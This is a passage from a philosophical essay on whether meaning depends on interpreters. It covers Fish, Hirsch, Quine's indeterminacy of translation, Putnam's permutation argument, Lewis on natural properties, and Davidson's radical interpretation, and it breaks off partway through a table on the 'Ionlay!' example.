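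Fish avoids this result by making meanings the property of interpretive communities, groups of people who share ways of reading. In Parker's interview, *Stanley Fish*, Fish says he introduced these communities to get around the question of whether meaning resides in the text or in the reader. A reader can then be wrong by the standards of a community. In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?* (1980), Fish agrees with the critic Wayne Booth that we are right to rule out some readings, but he thinks the institution of literary study rules them out, not the text. One of his students knew that she could win approval in any class by finding a tension between nature and culture in the assigned text, but that at her university at that time she couldn't argue that the ghost of her Aunt Tilly had inspired it.

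Pharmacists and patients belong to a community too, so the patient with the tablets is wrong after all. But what if a whole community misreads something? Another critic had said that nobody could seriously read William Faulkner's story "A Rose for Emily" as being about an Eskimo. Fish replies that critics would soon produce such readings if they found a letter in which Faulkner confided that he believed he was an Eskimo changeling. He also imagines a scholar using a newly found letter or lost manuscript to persuade people that Jane Austen admired the pompous Mr Collins in *Pride and Prejudice*.

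Fish uses these examples to argue that no reading is impossible in itself. Yet in both, critics change their minds because they learn something about the author, which is what Hirsch would advise. Fish can answer that critics have to interpret the letter too, and that a different community might not care what Faulkner believed. But critics who cared what he believed before the letter turned up would say they had missed something in the story, not just that their conventions had changed.

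### Disagreement and communication

In 1954 the critic Kathleen Raine argued that the tiger in William Blake's poem "The Tyger" is plainly evil. Ten years later Hirsch argued that the poem celebrates the tiger's holiness. Both cited the word "forests". Raine held that forests in Blake always belong to the fallen world, while Hirsch thought the word suggested tall, straight, orderly forms. Fish uses the case to argue that critics find the evidence their interpretations require, so the evidence can't show which interpretation is right.

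If the poem means one thing for Raine, another for Hirsch, and has no other meaning, it is hard to see what they disagree about. They would be like two people, one saying "I'm hungry" and the other "I'm not". Some philosophers accept this kind of result. Nesher, in *The Epistemology of "Text" Meaning*, argues that a text can have several true interpretations, each based on a different context, and that these do not contradict one another. Fish thinks the critics do disagree. He traces the disagreement to their assumptions, and says that each is trying to win the right to specify what the facts are. This is a real conflict, but it is more about who prevails than about who is correct. Fish also writes that Raine and Hirsch clearly can't both be right, but he is not entitled to this claim if each is right from a different point of view.

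Cappelen's theory has a similar consequence in a case from John MacFarlane. At work, you tell a colleague that you know your car is in your driveway. The colleague asks how you know that nobody has stolen it. You admit that you don't, and say your earlier remark was false. MacFarlane takes this as evidence that a single proposition can be true by the standards of one conversation and false by those of another. On Cappelen's account, you are instead considering a different proposition. Relative to the later conversation, your first remark asserts that your knowledge meets a strict standard, which was never true. Relative to the earlier conversation, it may have asserted something less demanding. You can therefore sincerely reject the remark without rejecting what you originally meant.

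Communication is a further difficulty, because speakers want some control over what they say and, as Sweeney points out in *The utility of content-relativism*, other people hold them responsible for it. If every interpreter's situation could fix the reference of "I" and "today", Caitlin's remark about her shoes could also assert that John is wearing red shoes on 1 January 2030. People would be more careful about saying "I love you" in a crowded room if anyone who heard it could correctly take "you" to refer to them.

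One reply is that communication doesn't require identical meanings. The person whose mermaid has legs agrees with other people that mermaids live in the sea and that sailors tell stories about them. This is enough for most conversations, though not for those that depend on what a mermaid looks like. Von Glasersfeld's idea of fit explains how such partial agreement can be useful, and how people increase it by correcting each other. But the reply raises a problem for the relativist. If a sign had no meaning beyond what each person took it to mean, no one could understand it better than anyone else, however similar their interpretations were.

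Another reply is to restrict relativism to some expressions. The philosopher Andy Egan imagines a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you", which expresses that Jesus loves Frank when Frank drives past and that Jesus loves Daniel when Daniel does. Sweeney answers that the reader doesn't have to fix the meaning here, because the person behind the billboard can intend "you" to pick out whoever reads it. She finds a better case in the word "might". Ginger says that Fred might be practising his rumba, and Bing, who has just seen Fred at lunch, says no. Ginger wants to find out where Fred is, so she has a reason to let people with better information assess her remark by what they know. Content relativism can then explain why she may either withdraw the remark or insist that it was true given what she knew. This restricted view is compatible with communication, but it doesn't support the idea that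 all meaning is relative to interpreters.

### Applying the thesis to itself

Hirsch recalls a theorist who denied that correct interpretation was possible and then told Hirsch that he had misinterpreted the theorist's writings. When followers of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger accuse Hirsch of misunderstanding Heidegger, he is willing to concede the point. Their accusation implies that Heidegger's text has a stable meaning and that they have understood it.

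This is embarrassing for a relativist who complains of being misread, but does it refute relativism? Take the sentence "A text means only what each reader takes it to mean". If the sentence is true of itself, it has one meaning for the relativist and may have another for a critic. What the relativist takes it to mean could still be true, and true for everyone. Hirsch asks why relativism should be the only principle exempt from a universal relativism, but relativism about meaning doesn't imply relativism about truth. Cappelen accepts a form of the first and rejects the second. Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Herman Cappelen* sums up his view of truth as "if something is true, it is true full stop". (Someone who denies that anything has content at all faces a more serious charge of self-refutation.)

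However, the relativist loses the grounds for calling some readings misreadings. A critic might take the sentence to mean that every text has one fixed meaning, and agree with it. The relativist could then only try to get the critic to read it differently.

Fish accepted in 1976 that his own claims were interpretations. He called his method a "superior fiction" and wrote that it relieved him of the obligation to be right and required only that he be interesting. This position is consistent, but it gives Hirsch no reason to change his mind unless Hirsch already shares Fish's assumptions or finds them more interesting than his own.

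### Meaning and significance

Von Glasersfeld imagines a woman, Susan, who picks up a sheet of paper in a car park with "Thursday, November 11th, 3 p.m." written on it. She understands the words, but she has no idea why anyone wrote them. If she had found the sheet attached to her own car, she would have looked for a sender and a purpose.

Suppose that Susan's father's funeral is at the time given in the note. The note would then affect her as it would affect nobody else, and she might say that it meant a great deal to her. The relativist is right that what Hirsch calls significance varies from person to person, and we needn't look for one correct significance. But the note has this significance for Susan only because she has understood which day and hour it specifies. If she had misread "11th" as "17th", she might have thrown it away, and she would have been wrong about the date.

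Hirsch draws the same distinction for "vegetable love", a phrase from the seventeenth-century English poet Andrew Marvell. Today the words may call up a cabbage, but in Marvell's time "vegetable" could describe anything that grows as plants do. Hirsch thinks we can enjoy the new association as long as we don't confuse it with what Marvell meant. Theopolis Institute's *Meaning and Significance* (2008) agrees that readers can tell the two apart, but denies that this requires a fixed meaning in the text. Readers only have to be able to consider the phrase from the standpoint of Marvell's time and their own at once. A modern reader can still misread the phrase by being mistaken about how people used "vegetable" in the 1650s, even if the word had no meaning apart from the people who used it.

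## Many interpretations that fit all the evidence

Interpreter relativists need a reason to think that no reading is better than its rivals. Von Glasersfeld's point that readers can't get inside an author's head shows at most that they can't tell which reading is right. The American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam had stronger arguments. They argued that even if we had all the evidence, several conflicting interpretations would fit it equally well. If so, meaning is indeterminate, in the sense that no fact decides between the rivals, rather than just unknown. Quine thought some questions about meaning have no answer.

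The interpreter in these arguments is an imagined figure with unlimited evidence, so they don't depend on the limitations of actual readers.

### A linguist without a dictionary

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist studying a language that has no bilingual speakers and no known relatives. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

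The linguist can't test this guess just by listening. Suppose three of the local sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Someone who sees a white rabbit will probably volunteer only one of them, so the linguist won't learn that the speaker would have agreed to the other two. The linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and note whether people assent, dissent or do neither.

To do this, the linguist has to recognise assent. Gestures are unreliable, since Turkish gestures for yes and no are nearly the reverse of English ones. Suppose people often answer "Evet" or "Yok", and the linguist suspects that one means "yes" and the other "no". The linguist can repeat people's own remarks back to them. If they usually reply "Evet", it is probably the word for "yes".

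Quine calls what the linguist can find out by such questions the stimulus meaning of a sentence. For a speaker at a given time, it consists of the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence and those that would prompt dissent. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light that reaches the eyes over a short period. Quine uses stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. A stimulation *s* belongs to the affirmative part of the stimulus meaning if, for some other stimulation *s′*, the speaker would dissent if asked after *s′* and then assent if asked again after *s*.

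The definition requires a change of answer because people assent to some sentences no matter what they see. Someone who knows that a friend is out tracking a giraffe will agree all day that somebody is tracking a giraffe, but the trees and huts in view don't prompt the agreement.

"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if the same stimulations prompt assent to both and the same ones prompt dissent from both. Quine admits that the match will rarely be perfect. Local people may know of a fly that lives near rabbits, and assent to "Gavagai?" when they see the fly beside something moving in the grass. The linguist, who has never heard of the fly, would not assent to "Rabbit?". Quine sees no clear way to separate what people know about the word from what they all know about rabbits.

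Some words are easier to translate. If an expression turns every short sentence that people assent to into one they dissent from, and vice versa, the linguist can translate it as "not". Quine thinks we can ask for nothing more. There are similar tests for "and" and "or", but not for "all", plural endings or "is the same as".

### Rabbits and their parts

Even if "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match perfectly as sentences, the word "gavagai" may not refer to rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit, and a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the rabbit's history. "Rabbit", "Undetached rabbit part" and "Rabbit stage" therefore have the same stimulus meaning as one-word sentences, even though the terms refer to different things.

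Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of it. Pointing to the ear, then to the foot, and asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't settle the matter either, because the linguist must first translate "is the same as". If the local expression means that and "gavagai" refers to parts, the answer should be no. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the expression might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as". An ear and a foot can be parts of the same rabbit, so a "yes" fits both translations of "gavagai".

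Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this kind of test. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a translator can always compensate with another change elsewhere, although the resulting translation manual may be very odd. Quine would also choose "rabbit" in practice, but in "Ontological Relativity" (quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies*, 2013) he says the linguist imposes the preference for whole, enduring objects on a matter that is objectively indeterminate.

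### From missing evidence to missing fact

The rabbit example shows only that we can't tell from behaviour what "gavagai" refers to. To conclude that there is no fact to discover, Quine relies on a form of physicalism on which a question has an answer only if the physical facts settle it. For example, the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas settles how hot the gas is. Quine also holds that the physical facts relevant to translation are facts about how people are disposed to respond in observable circumstances. Since those dispositions fit both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", he concludes that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

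Philosophers call this the argument from below because it starts with the parts of sentences. It concerns only reference, and the rival translations agree about which whole sentences are true. Quine put more weight on an argument from above, which starts with whole theories. Suppose that two rival physical theories, A and B, fit all possible observations. A linguist who accepts A wants to translate the theory of a foreign physicist. The linguist can use stimulus meanings to match sentences that report observations, but sentences about neutrinos or the curvature of space have much looser ties to what anyone sees. The linguist can therefore translate the foreigner as believing A or as believing B. Quine calls the question of which theory the foreigner really believes one "whose very significance I would put in doubt" (quoted in Darmstadter 1974). Here the same foreign sentence can be true on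 one translation and false on the other.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that all scientific theories go beyond their evidence, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees. He saw no reason to treat translation differently. Quine answered that once we accept a theory of nature, we have settled what we count as the facts about trees, but not how to translate the foreigner, because both translations fit everything in that theory.

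This answer assumes that the facts about nature leave translation open, and Quine assumes this because he counts only facts about behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kirk objects that this assumption makes the argument from above unnecessary. If facts about stimulus meaning are the only facts about translation, and they fit several translations, indeterminacy follows without any mention of A and B.

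### Three people at a table

Putnam popularised another argument, which doesn't rely on Quine's view of the evidence. It is a proof that knowing which sentences of a language are true and which are false would not tell us what its words refer to. An example with three people shows how the proof works.

Ann, Ben and Cal are sitting at a round table, with Ben on Ann's left and Cal on Ben's left. Ann and Ben sing, but Cal doesn't. Among the three, Ann admires only Ben, Ben admires only Cal, and Cal admires no one. Let φ be the function that takes each person to the person on their left, so φ(Ann) = Ben, φ(Ben) = Cal and φ(Cal) = Ann. This is a permutation, a rearrangement that leaves nobody out and uses nobody twice.

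We shift every name and predicate by φ. Each name now refers to the person to the left of its usual bearer, and "sings" applies to whoever is to the left of a singer. We shift both people in each pair that "admires" applies to.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Cal |
| "Cal" | Cal | Ann |
| "sings" | Ann and Ben | Ben and Cal |
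| "admires" | Ann–Ben, Ben–Cal | Ben–Cal, Cal–Ann |

"Ann sings" is still true, because "Ann" now refers to Ben and "sings" now applies to Ben. "Cal sings" is still false, because "Cal" now refers to Ann and "sings" no longer applies to her. "Ben admires Cal" is still true, because Cal–Ann is on the new list of pairs for "admires".

The same holds for every sentence we can build from these words with "not", "and", "or", "everyone", "someone" and "is the same person as":

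1. **Simple sentences.** Suppose a name usually refers to *a* and a predicate usually applies to the members of a set *F*. After the shift, the name refers to φ(*a*), and the predicate applies to φ(*x*) for each *x* in *F*. Since φ never takes two people to the same person, φ(*a*) is in the new set exactly when *a* is in *F*. The same reasoning covers pairs. It also covers identity, because φ(*a*) = φ(*b*) exactly when *a* = *b*.
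2. **"Not", "and" and "or".** The truth value of a compound sentence depends only on the truth values of its parts. If the parts keep theirs, so does the compound.
3. **"Everyone" and "someone".** By the first two steps, a condition such as "*x* sings" holds of φ(*d*) on the shifted interpretation exactly when it holds of *d* on the usual one. As *d* runs through all three people, so does φ(*d*). The condition therefore holds of everyone, or of someone, on both interpretations or on neither. We can repeat this step for sentences with several such words, such as "Everyone admires someone".

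There are six permutations of three people. One leaves everybody in place, so there are five shifted interpretations. With ten people there would be more than 3.6 million.

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a geographical example. Suppose "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" would still be true in exactly the same circumstances. Philosophers have extended the proof to languages that can express possibility and necessity, so it doesn't depend on looking only at what is actually true (Williams 2005, *Eligibility and Inscrutability*).

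The proof assumes that only facts about whole sentences restrict what words refer to. Someone who thinks "Ann" refers to Ann because of a causal link between her and the name can reject the shifted interpretation, since Ben has no such link to the name. Williams accepts this limit, but thinks Quine's rabbit example arguably threatens even a causal theory. Any causal chain from a rabbit to the word "gavagai" also seems to lead from the rabbit's parts.

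### An ideal theory that cannot be false

Putnam used similar reasoning against metaphysical realism. On this view the world is as it is independently of our theories, so even a theory that is ideal by our standards might be false. Putnam argued that it couldn't be:

1. An ideal theory is consistent and agrees with every observation.
2. Every consistent theory has a model, which is a collection of objects and an assignment of them to the theory's words that makes all its sentences true.
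3. If the world contains enough things, we can assign them to the words in the same pattern.
4. On that interpretation, the theory is true of the world.
5. Nothing makes that interpretation wrong.

For example, Williams describes a theory with only two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". We can make both true using only the numbers 0 and 1, with no real dogs, if we let "dog" apply only to 0. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that the argument would work for any theory, ideal or not, unless the theory is inconsistent or the world contains too few things. He compares Putnam's conclusion to a joke about a philosopher who says that a critic with a counterexample must have misunderstood him, because he meant there to be no counterexamples.

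The dispute is mainly about step 5. Khlentzos (2025) says in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* that the realist must explain what makes an interpretation the intended one, beyond its meeting every observational and theoretical constraint. An obvious candidate is causation. Perhaps "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam replied that this is just more theory. If we add the causal account to our ideal theory, we can reinterpret "cause" along with "cat", and the enlarged theory will be true on the new interpretation too.

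Lewis thinks this confuses a constraint with a sentence that describes it. Suppose we require that "Ann" refer to the person who answers to that name. The sentence "Ann answers to the name 'Ann'" is true on the shifted interpretation if we also shift "answers to". But our constraint also requires that the person an interpretation assigns the name to really answer to it. The shifted interpretation fails because it assigns "Ann" to Ben, who doesn't answer to that name.

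Putnam can ask what fixes the reference of the words "answers to" in our statement of the constraint, and then ask the same about our reply. Lewis concedes that whoever defends the constraint can't win the debate if the sceptic can keep asking this. But he writes that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another", so the constraint might still hold, and might fix the reference of the words that describe it.

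This disagreement stems from another about whether meaning requires an interpreter. Putnam wrote that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". Lewis agrees that if we fixed reference entirely by stipulation, every constraint would be one more thing we say or think, and would itself need interpretation. He concludes that we don't fix reference that way. On his view, what we say and think doesn't settle what we refer to, or even how reference works.

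### Natural properties and numbers

Lewis takes the missing constraint from a suggestion by G. H. Merrill that some things and classes are better candidates for reference than others because they follow real divisions in nature. Green things are alike in a way that grue things are not. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue", which applies to green things up to some date and to blue things afterwards.) Lewis's example of a poor candidate is a single object made of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. People can refer to such an object, as Lewis does, but an ordinary word shouldn't refer to it without a good reason. The right interpretation strikes the best balance between making our total theory true and assigning natural referents.

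According to Lewis, the most natural properties are those that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. The longer it takes to define another property in terms of these, the less natural it is. This counts against the shifted interpretation of our three people, in which "sings" means "is on the left of someone who sings". Defining that property takes everything in the definition of singing and more.

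The constraint is less useful for Quine's rabbits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as favouring rabbits over undetached rabbit parts, but Lewis says in a footnote that rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He was content with some moderate indeterminacy.

Williams argues that the constraint can also select an absurd interpretation. It rules out shifted interpretations because we describe them by adding something to the usual one. But Putnam's method can also build an interpretation from scratch, as we did with 0 and 1. Suppose everything we ordinarily take for granted is consistent with there being exactly *n* things. We can then use the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1 as referents and list which of them each predicate applies to. The list would have an enormous but finite length, *m*.

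The usual interpretation competes with this list. The length of the usual interpretation depends on how long it takes to define words like "human" and "table" in terms of fundamental physics. Imagine a world just like ours from quarks upwards, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles, which consist of still smaller ones. Every extra layer makes the definition of "human" longer, while *m* stays the same. With enough layers, the interpretation in terms of numbers becomes the simpler one. The people in that world behave exactly as we do, but by Lewis's standard the usual interpretation of their words is wrong, and one on which their names for each other refer to numbers is better.

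Williams calls these worlds Pythagorean and says we have no grounds for confidence that ours isn't one, because we don't know whether *m* is greater than the length of the usual interpretation. A defender of Lewis could reply that being human is itself a perfectly natural property, so extra layers of particles make no difference. Williams thinks this is a large metaphysical commitment to make for the sake of a theory of reference. His objection applies to a theory that fixes reference by making our commonplace beliefs true. He leaves open whether Lewis's other account, which starts from linguistic conventions, avoids it.

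The objection is a good reason to doubt that length of definition is the right measure of naturalness. But it doesn't support Putnam's conclusion that the interpretation in terms of numbers is as good as the usual one. Williams treats that conclusion as unacceptable too, and uses the absurdity of both results to argue that Lewis's theory needs repair.

### Whether Quine's evidence is too thin

Quine says it would be inappropriate to look deep into a speaker's head even if we could, because he is interested in the use of language that people learn from each other, and they learn it from public behaviour. Physicalism alone doesn't justify this restriction, because facts about brains are physical too. Yoes reports the complaint that indeterminacy is hardly surprising if one begins with behaviourist assumptions. On this view, "meaning" could be a theoretical term in a science of language, as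 "neutrino" is in physics, and we could judge the whole theory by how well it explains what people say. Quine in particular should be sympathetic, since he had argued that we test scientific statements against the evidence together and not one at a time.

This is a serious problem for the step from behaviour to the absence of a fact. But it isn't clear how far additional evidence would help. Lewis allowed his interpreter to know all the physical facts about a person, yet in 1975 he was still suspicious of any supposedly objective method for settling whether "gavagai" applies to enduring rabbits or to time-slices of them. More evidence about whole sentences won't help against the permutation proof, which already takes the truth value of every sentence as given. We would need evidence that bears on individual words, such as a causal link between a name and its bearer.

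Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock object that people know what they themselves mean. If there is no fact about whether a foreigner's word refers to rabbits or rabbit parts, there is no such fact about an English speaker's "rabbit" either. Yet English speakers seem to know that they aren't talking about rabbit parts. They can't show this by saying "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits", because "rabbit" and "rabbits" refer to the same things on every interpretation, so the sentence is true on all of them. But speakers seem to know more about their own meaning than that this sentence is true, so the objection still stands.

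### Scales and schemes

Suppose that several schemes of interpretation fit everything that could count for or against them. A scheme here is a translation manual or an assignment of referents to words, such as the shifted interpretation of "Ann", "Ben" and "Cal". There are three different things one might conclude:

- **There is no fact at all.** The question of whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits has no answer. A linguist who says "rabbits" and one who says "rabbit parts" are each choosing a convenient translation, and neither has discovered the correct one.
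- **There is a fact relative to a scheme.** "Gavagai" refers to rabbits according to one manual and to rabbit parts according to another, and it makes no sense to ask which it refers to apart from any manual.
- **There is a fact about what all good schemes share.** "Gavagai", as a sentence, reports that there is a rabbit about, and every good manual has to respect that.

Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. Three bowls of water at 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are at 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The second bowl's temperature is 20 only on the Celsius scale. We can't infer from 20 being twice 10 that this bowl is twice as hot as the first, since 68 isn't twice 50. But whichever scale we use, the third bowl is the hottest, and the difference between the first two equals the difference between the last two.

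Likewise, in our example with three people, whether "Ann" refers to Ann varies from scheme to scheme. But on every scheme "Ann sings" is true, "Ann" and "Ben" refer to different people, and "sings" applies to exactly two people. Even if the permuted schemes are all equally good, these last three are still facts about the language, and they are the same for everyone.

Davidson extended the comparison to a second kind of indeterminacy, in which truth values do change from one interpretation to another. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We can take the speaker to mean green by "blue" and to have a true belief about emeralds, or to mean blue and to have a false one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thinks either choice is acceptable if we stick to it and adjust the rest of our interpretation to fit. Both interpretations have to account for the same pattern in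 what the speaker says about emeralds, grass and the sky. Unlike Quine, Davidson doesn't conclude that there are no facts about meaning, just as we don't conclude from the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit that there are no facts about temperature.

The comparison is less convincing for Quine's argument from above. A formula converts every Celsius reading into a Fahrenheit reading of the same temperature, but Quine thinks two good manuals can translate the same foreign sentence into English sentences that are not equivalent in any plausible sense. If he is right, the manuals may share little beyond their treatment of observations and of words like "not" and "and". But he supports this claim with general reasoning about theories rather than with two worked-out manuals for a language, so it is hard to tell how far good manuals could diverge.

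Of these three conclusions, only the one about facts relative to a scheme makes meaning relative, and a scheme is not an interpreter. A French tourist and an American who read the same Celsius thermometer both get 20, and either can learn to use Fahrenheit. If a scheme replaced *I* in M(*s*, *I*), the value would be the same whoever applied the scheme. The shifted scheme assigned "Ann" to Ben before anyone thought of using it. People can misapply a scheme, just as they can misread a thermometer.

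Even if Quine is right, the patient who took "no more than two tablets" to mean at least two can't claim that this reading is as good as the pharmacist's. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, describes the doctrine as the denial that there is a unique correct way to understand another person's sentences. This doesn't imply that every way is correct. A rival scheme would have to fit everything English speakers say and do with "no", "more" and "two", in shops and on road signs as well as on medicine bottles. The patient had no such scheme and had overlooked a word.

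## Meaning as what an ideal interpreter would attribute

According to interpretationism, people mean and think whatever the best overall interpretation attributes to them, and an interpretation has to fit what they say and do. Actual readers have no special authority, because the theory appeals at most to an ideal interpreter.

Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each developed a version of this view. They disagree about what evidence an interpretation must fit and whether the theory needs an interpreter.

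### Sentences held true

Davidson asked what someone could know that would let them understand a speaker whose language and attitudes were both unknown to them. A translation manual wouldn't be enough. A person who knows neither German nor Turkish could own a perfect German–Turkish dictionary and still understand nothing in either language. Davidson therefore wanted a theory that states when each of the speaker's sentences is true, and he took its form from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. For a tiny part of German, three rules are enough:

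1. "Es regnet" is true when someone says it if and only if it is raining there at that time.
2. "Es schneit" is true when someone says it if and only if it is snowing there at that time.
3. Two sentences joined by "und" make a true sentence if and only if both of them are true.

Speakers can keep adding "und" indefinitely, so these rules cover infinitely many sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* notes that such a theory is empirical. An interpreter constructs it to explain what speakers say, whether in the field or in line at the supermarket.

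The evidence consists of the sentences a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which the speaker holds them true. Davidson assumes that an interpreter can recognise this attitude before knowing what any of the sentences mean, much as Quine's linguist recognises assent. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig notes that Davidson treats this as an intermediate stage. Holding a sentence true is already a state of mind, and the interpreter must ultimately justify attributing even that from behaviour alone.

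A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what the speaker believes. If Kurt holds "Es regnet" true on a dry day, either the words don't mean that it is raining or Kurt is wrong about the weather. Davidson's solution is to hold one unknown fixed and solve for the other, a method that Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, traces to Frank Ramsey's work on decision theory. The interpreter provisionally assumes that Kurt shares the interpreter's beliefs about Kurt's surroundings. If Kurt usually holds "Es regnet" true when it rains and not otherwise, the interpreter concludes that the sentence means that it is raining.

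This assumption is part of the principle of charity, the rule that a good interpretation makes its subject largely truthful and rational. The encyclopedia divides the principle into coherence, which requires the speaker's beliefs to fit together logically, and correspondence, which requires the speaker to respond to the same features of the world as the interpreter. Davidson argued that interpreters need charity because they can't even identify a mistake without a background of agreement. Someone's belief that whales are fish counts as a mistake about whales only because they agree with us about much else, such as that whales are huge and live in the sea. If they disagreed about all of it, we would have no reason to think the belief was about whales.

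The interpreter attributes a false belief when treating the speaker as right would make their behaviour hard to understand. Suppose Kurt sees water from a lawn sprinkler running down a window, says "Es regnet" and picks up an umbrella. It is simpler to suppose that Kurt thought it was raining than that "Es regnet" also covers sprinklers. Including sprinklers would complicate the first rule, and it wouldn't explain why Kurt puts the umbrella back when he opens the door.

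At first Davidson held that all understanding of speech involves radical interpretation. He later said that his account wasn't meant to explain directly how people understand each other in real life. Ellis asks why, in that case, we should expect it to explain what beliefs are. Someone with the old-fashioned view that beliefs are inner items that only their owner can observe could agree with everything Davidson says about how an interpreter has to proceed. Charity might be the interpreter's only way to find out about those items.

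Ellis argues that successful interpretation doesn't by itself show what belief is in general, just as the fact that a comfortable chair has to feel good to sit in doesn't show that all chairs feel good. Davidson also needs the premise that for every possible thinker, some possible interpreter who knew all of the thinker's potential behaviour could work out the thinker's beliefs. He accepted this premise, writing that "what we could not interpret is not thought". Others, such as the philosopher Colin McGinn, reject it. McGinn thinks there could be a person who systematically refuses to let experience shape their beliefs. Nobody could interpret such a person, but McGinn doesn't conclude that the person would have no beliefs. Ellis finds little in Davidson's work that would persuade McGinn.

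### A second creature

Davidson later added a claim about actual creatures. Suppose a child sees a table and says "table". The table, the light it reflects, the stimulation of the child's eyes and the signals to the brain all help to cause the word. Davidson held that if we consider the child alone, there is no answer to which of these causes the word is about, however much we know. If there is also an adult who responds both to tables and to the child, the causal chains leading to the child's and the adult's responses to the table run through different pairs of eyes but meet at the table. Davidson called this triangulation, and concluded that the word is about whatever is where the chains meet.

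In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig distinguishes this argument from another in which Davidson used the triangle as an analogy to argue that only creatures who communicate can have the concept of objective truth. A creature that never compared its reactions with anyone else's would have no use for the idea that it might be wrong.

The two causal chains meet at the table, which rules out the child's retina, but they also share every earlier cause, including the lamp that lit the table and the carpenter who built it. Davidson can answer that the word is about the nearest common cause. This still leaves open which aspect of the table the word is about, since the table is also brown and wooden. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, raises a more basic doubt. If a solitary creature has no thoughts about anything, it isn't clear how adding another creature in the same position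 would help.

Byrne points out in *Interpretivism* that if meaning requires an actual interpreter, a man whom nobody ever overhears saying "chair" does not refer to anything determinate by the word. Davidson could reply that an interpreter who had been there would have taken him to mean chairs. But then a hypothetical interpreter is enough, and the argument for an actual one fails. *What is interpretation? A dilemma for Davidson* (2014) describes a similar ambiguity. Interpretation can be the hypothetical construction of a truth theory or something people actually do when they talk, and the article argues that neither gives Davidson a theory of meaning.

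Claudine Verheggen is more sympathetic. In *Davidson's second person* (1997), she argues that Davidson had not shown that a language requires interaction with another person, but had provided much of what a successful argument would need. In *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (2018), she argues that his account of meaning was social from the start, rejecting the usual view that triangulation was a change of mind.

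Even if triangulation works, it doesn't make meaning relative to the second creature. The adult helps fix what "table" is about by responding to tables, not by deciding what the word means. A parent and a neighbour would fix it the same way.

### Karl and the physical facts

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allows much more evidence. He imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of all his particles, and his whole physical history. We also know how these facts depend on each other, and so how he would have moved if things had been different. But we know nothing about his mind. The problem is to work out from the physical facts what Karl believes and desires, expressed in both his language and ours, and what his sentences mean.

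Lewis proposes six principles, which he takes from common sense about people:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given the life he has had. |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons to move as he does. |
| Truthfulness | Karl tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of the people he talks to. |
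| Generativity | Finite and fairly simple rules give the meanings of Karl's sentences. |
| Manifestation | What Karl is disposed to say normally shows what he believes. |
| Triangle | Karl has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours. |

Lewis's principle of charity allows for more error on Karl's part than a rule that he should agree with us. If everyone Karl trusted told him that comets cause plagues, a charitable interpreter would attribute this belief to him, because we would probably have formed it in his place.

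Lewis also gives language a smaller role than Davidson does. He prefers to work out Karl's attitudes from all of his behaviour, including how he eats and walks, before working out what his words mean. But he doesn't insist on any order, because he isn't looking for a practical method. An interpretation is correct if it satisfies the principles better than its rivals, whether or not anyone thinks of it.

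Lewis accepts some indeterminacy about individual words, but he doesn't believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed two such interpretations, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the constraints.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, corrects one feature of this account. He had considered Karl in isolation, but the best interpretation has to fit Karl's kind as a whole. Lewis compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain physical state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17. In a defective calculator, the same state might have unusual effects, and nothing about that one machine would suggest the number. We still say the number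 is in the register, because that is what the state counts as in 58Cs generally. Karl's thoughts can therefore depend partly on other people as normal members of his kind, rather than as his interpreters.

### A lion in the long grass

One of the words Lewis imagines Karl using is "Ionlay!", which is Pig Latin for "Lion!" A small case built on this word shows how belief, desire and meaning depend on each other. Suppose that we watch Karl for a year and record the following:

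1. When a lion comes into view, Karl shouts "Ionlay!" and climbs a tree.
2. When a companion shouts "Ionlay!", Karl climbs a tree without looking round.
3. At dusk one day, a large yellow dog moves through the long grass. Karl shouts "Ionlay!" and climbs a tree.
4. The dog comes out of the grass. Karl climbs down and strokes it.

Here are three interpretations:

| | What "Ionlay!" means | What Karl believes at dusk | What Karl wants |
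|---|---|---|---|
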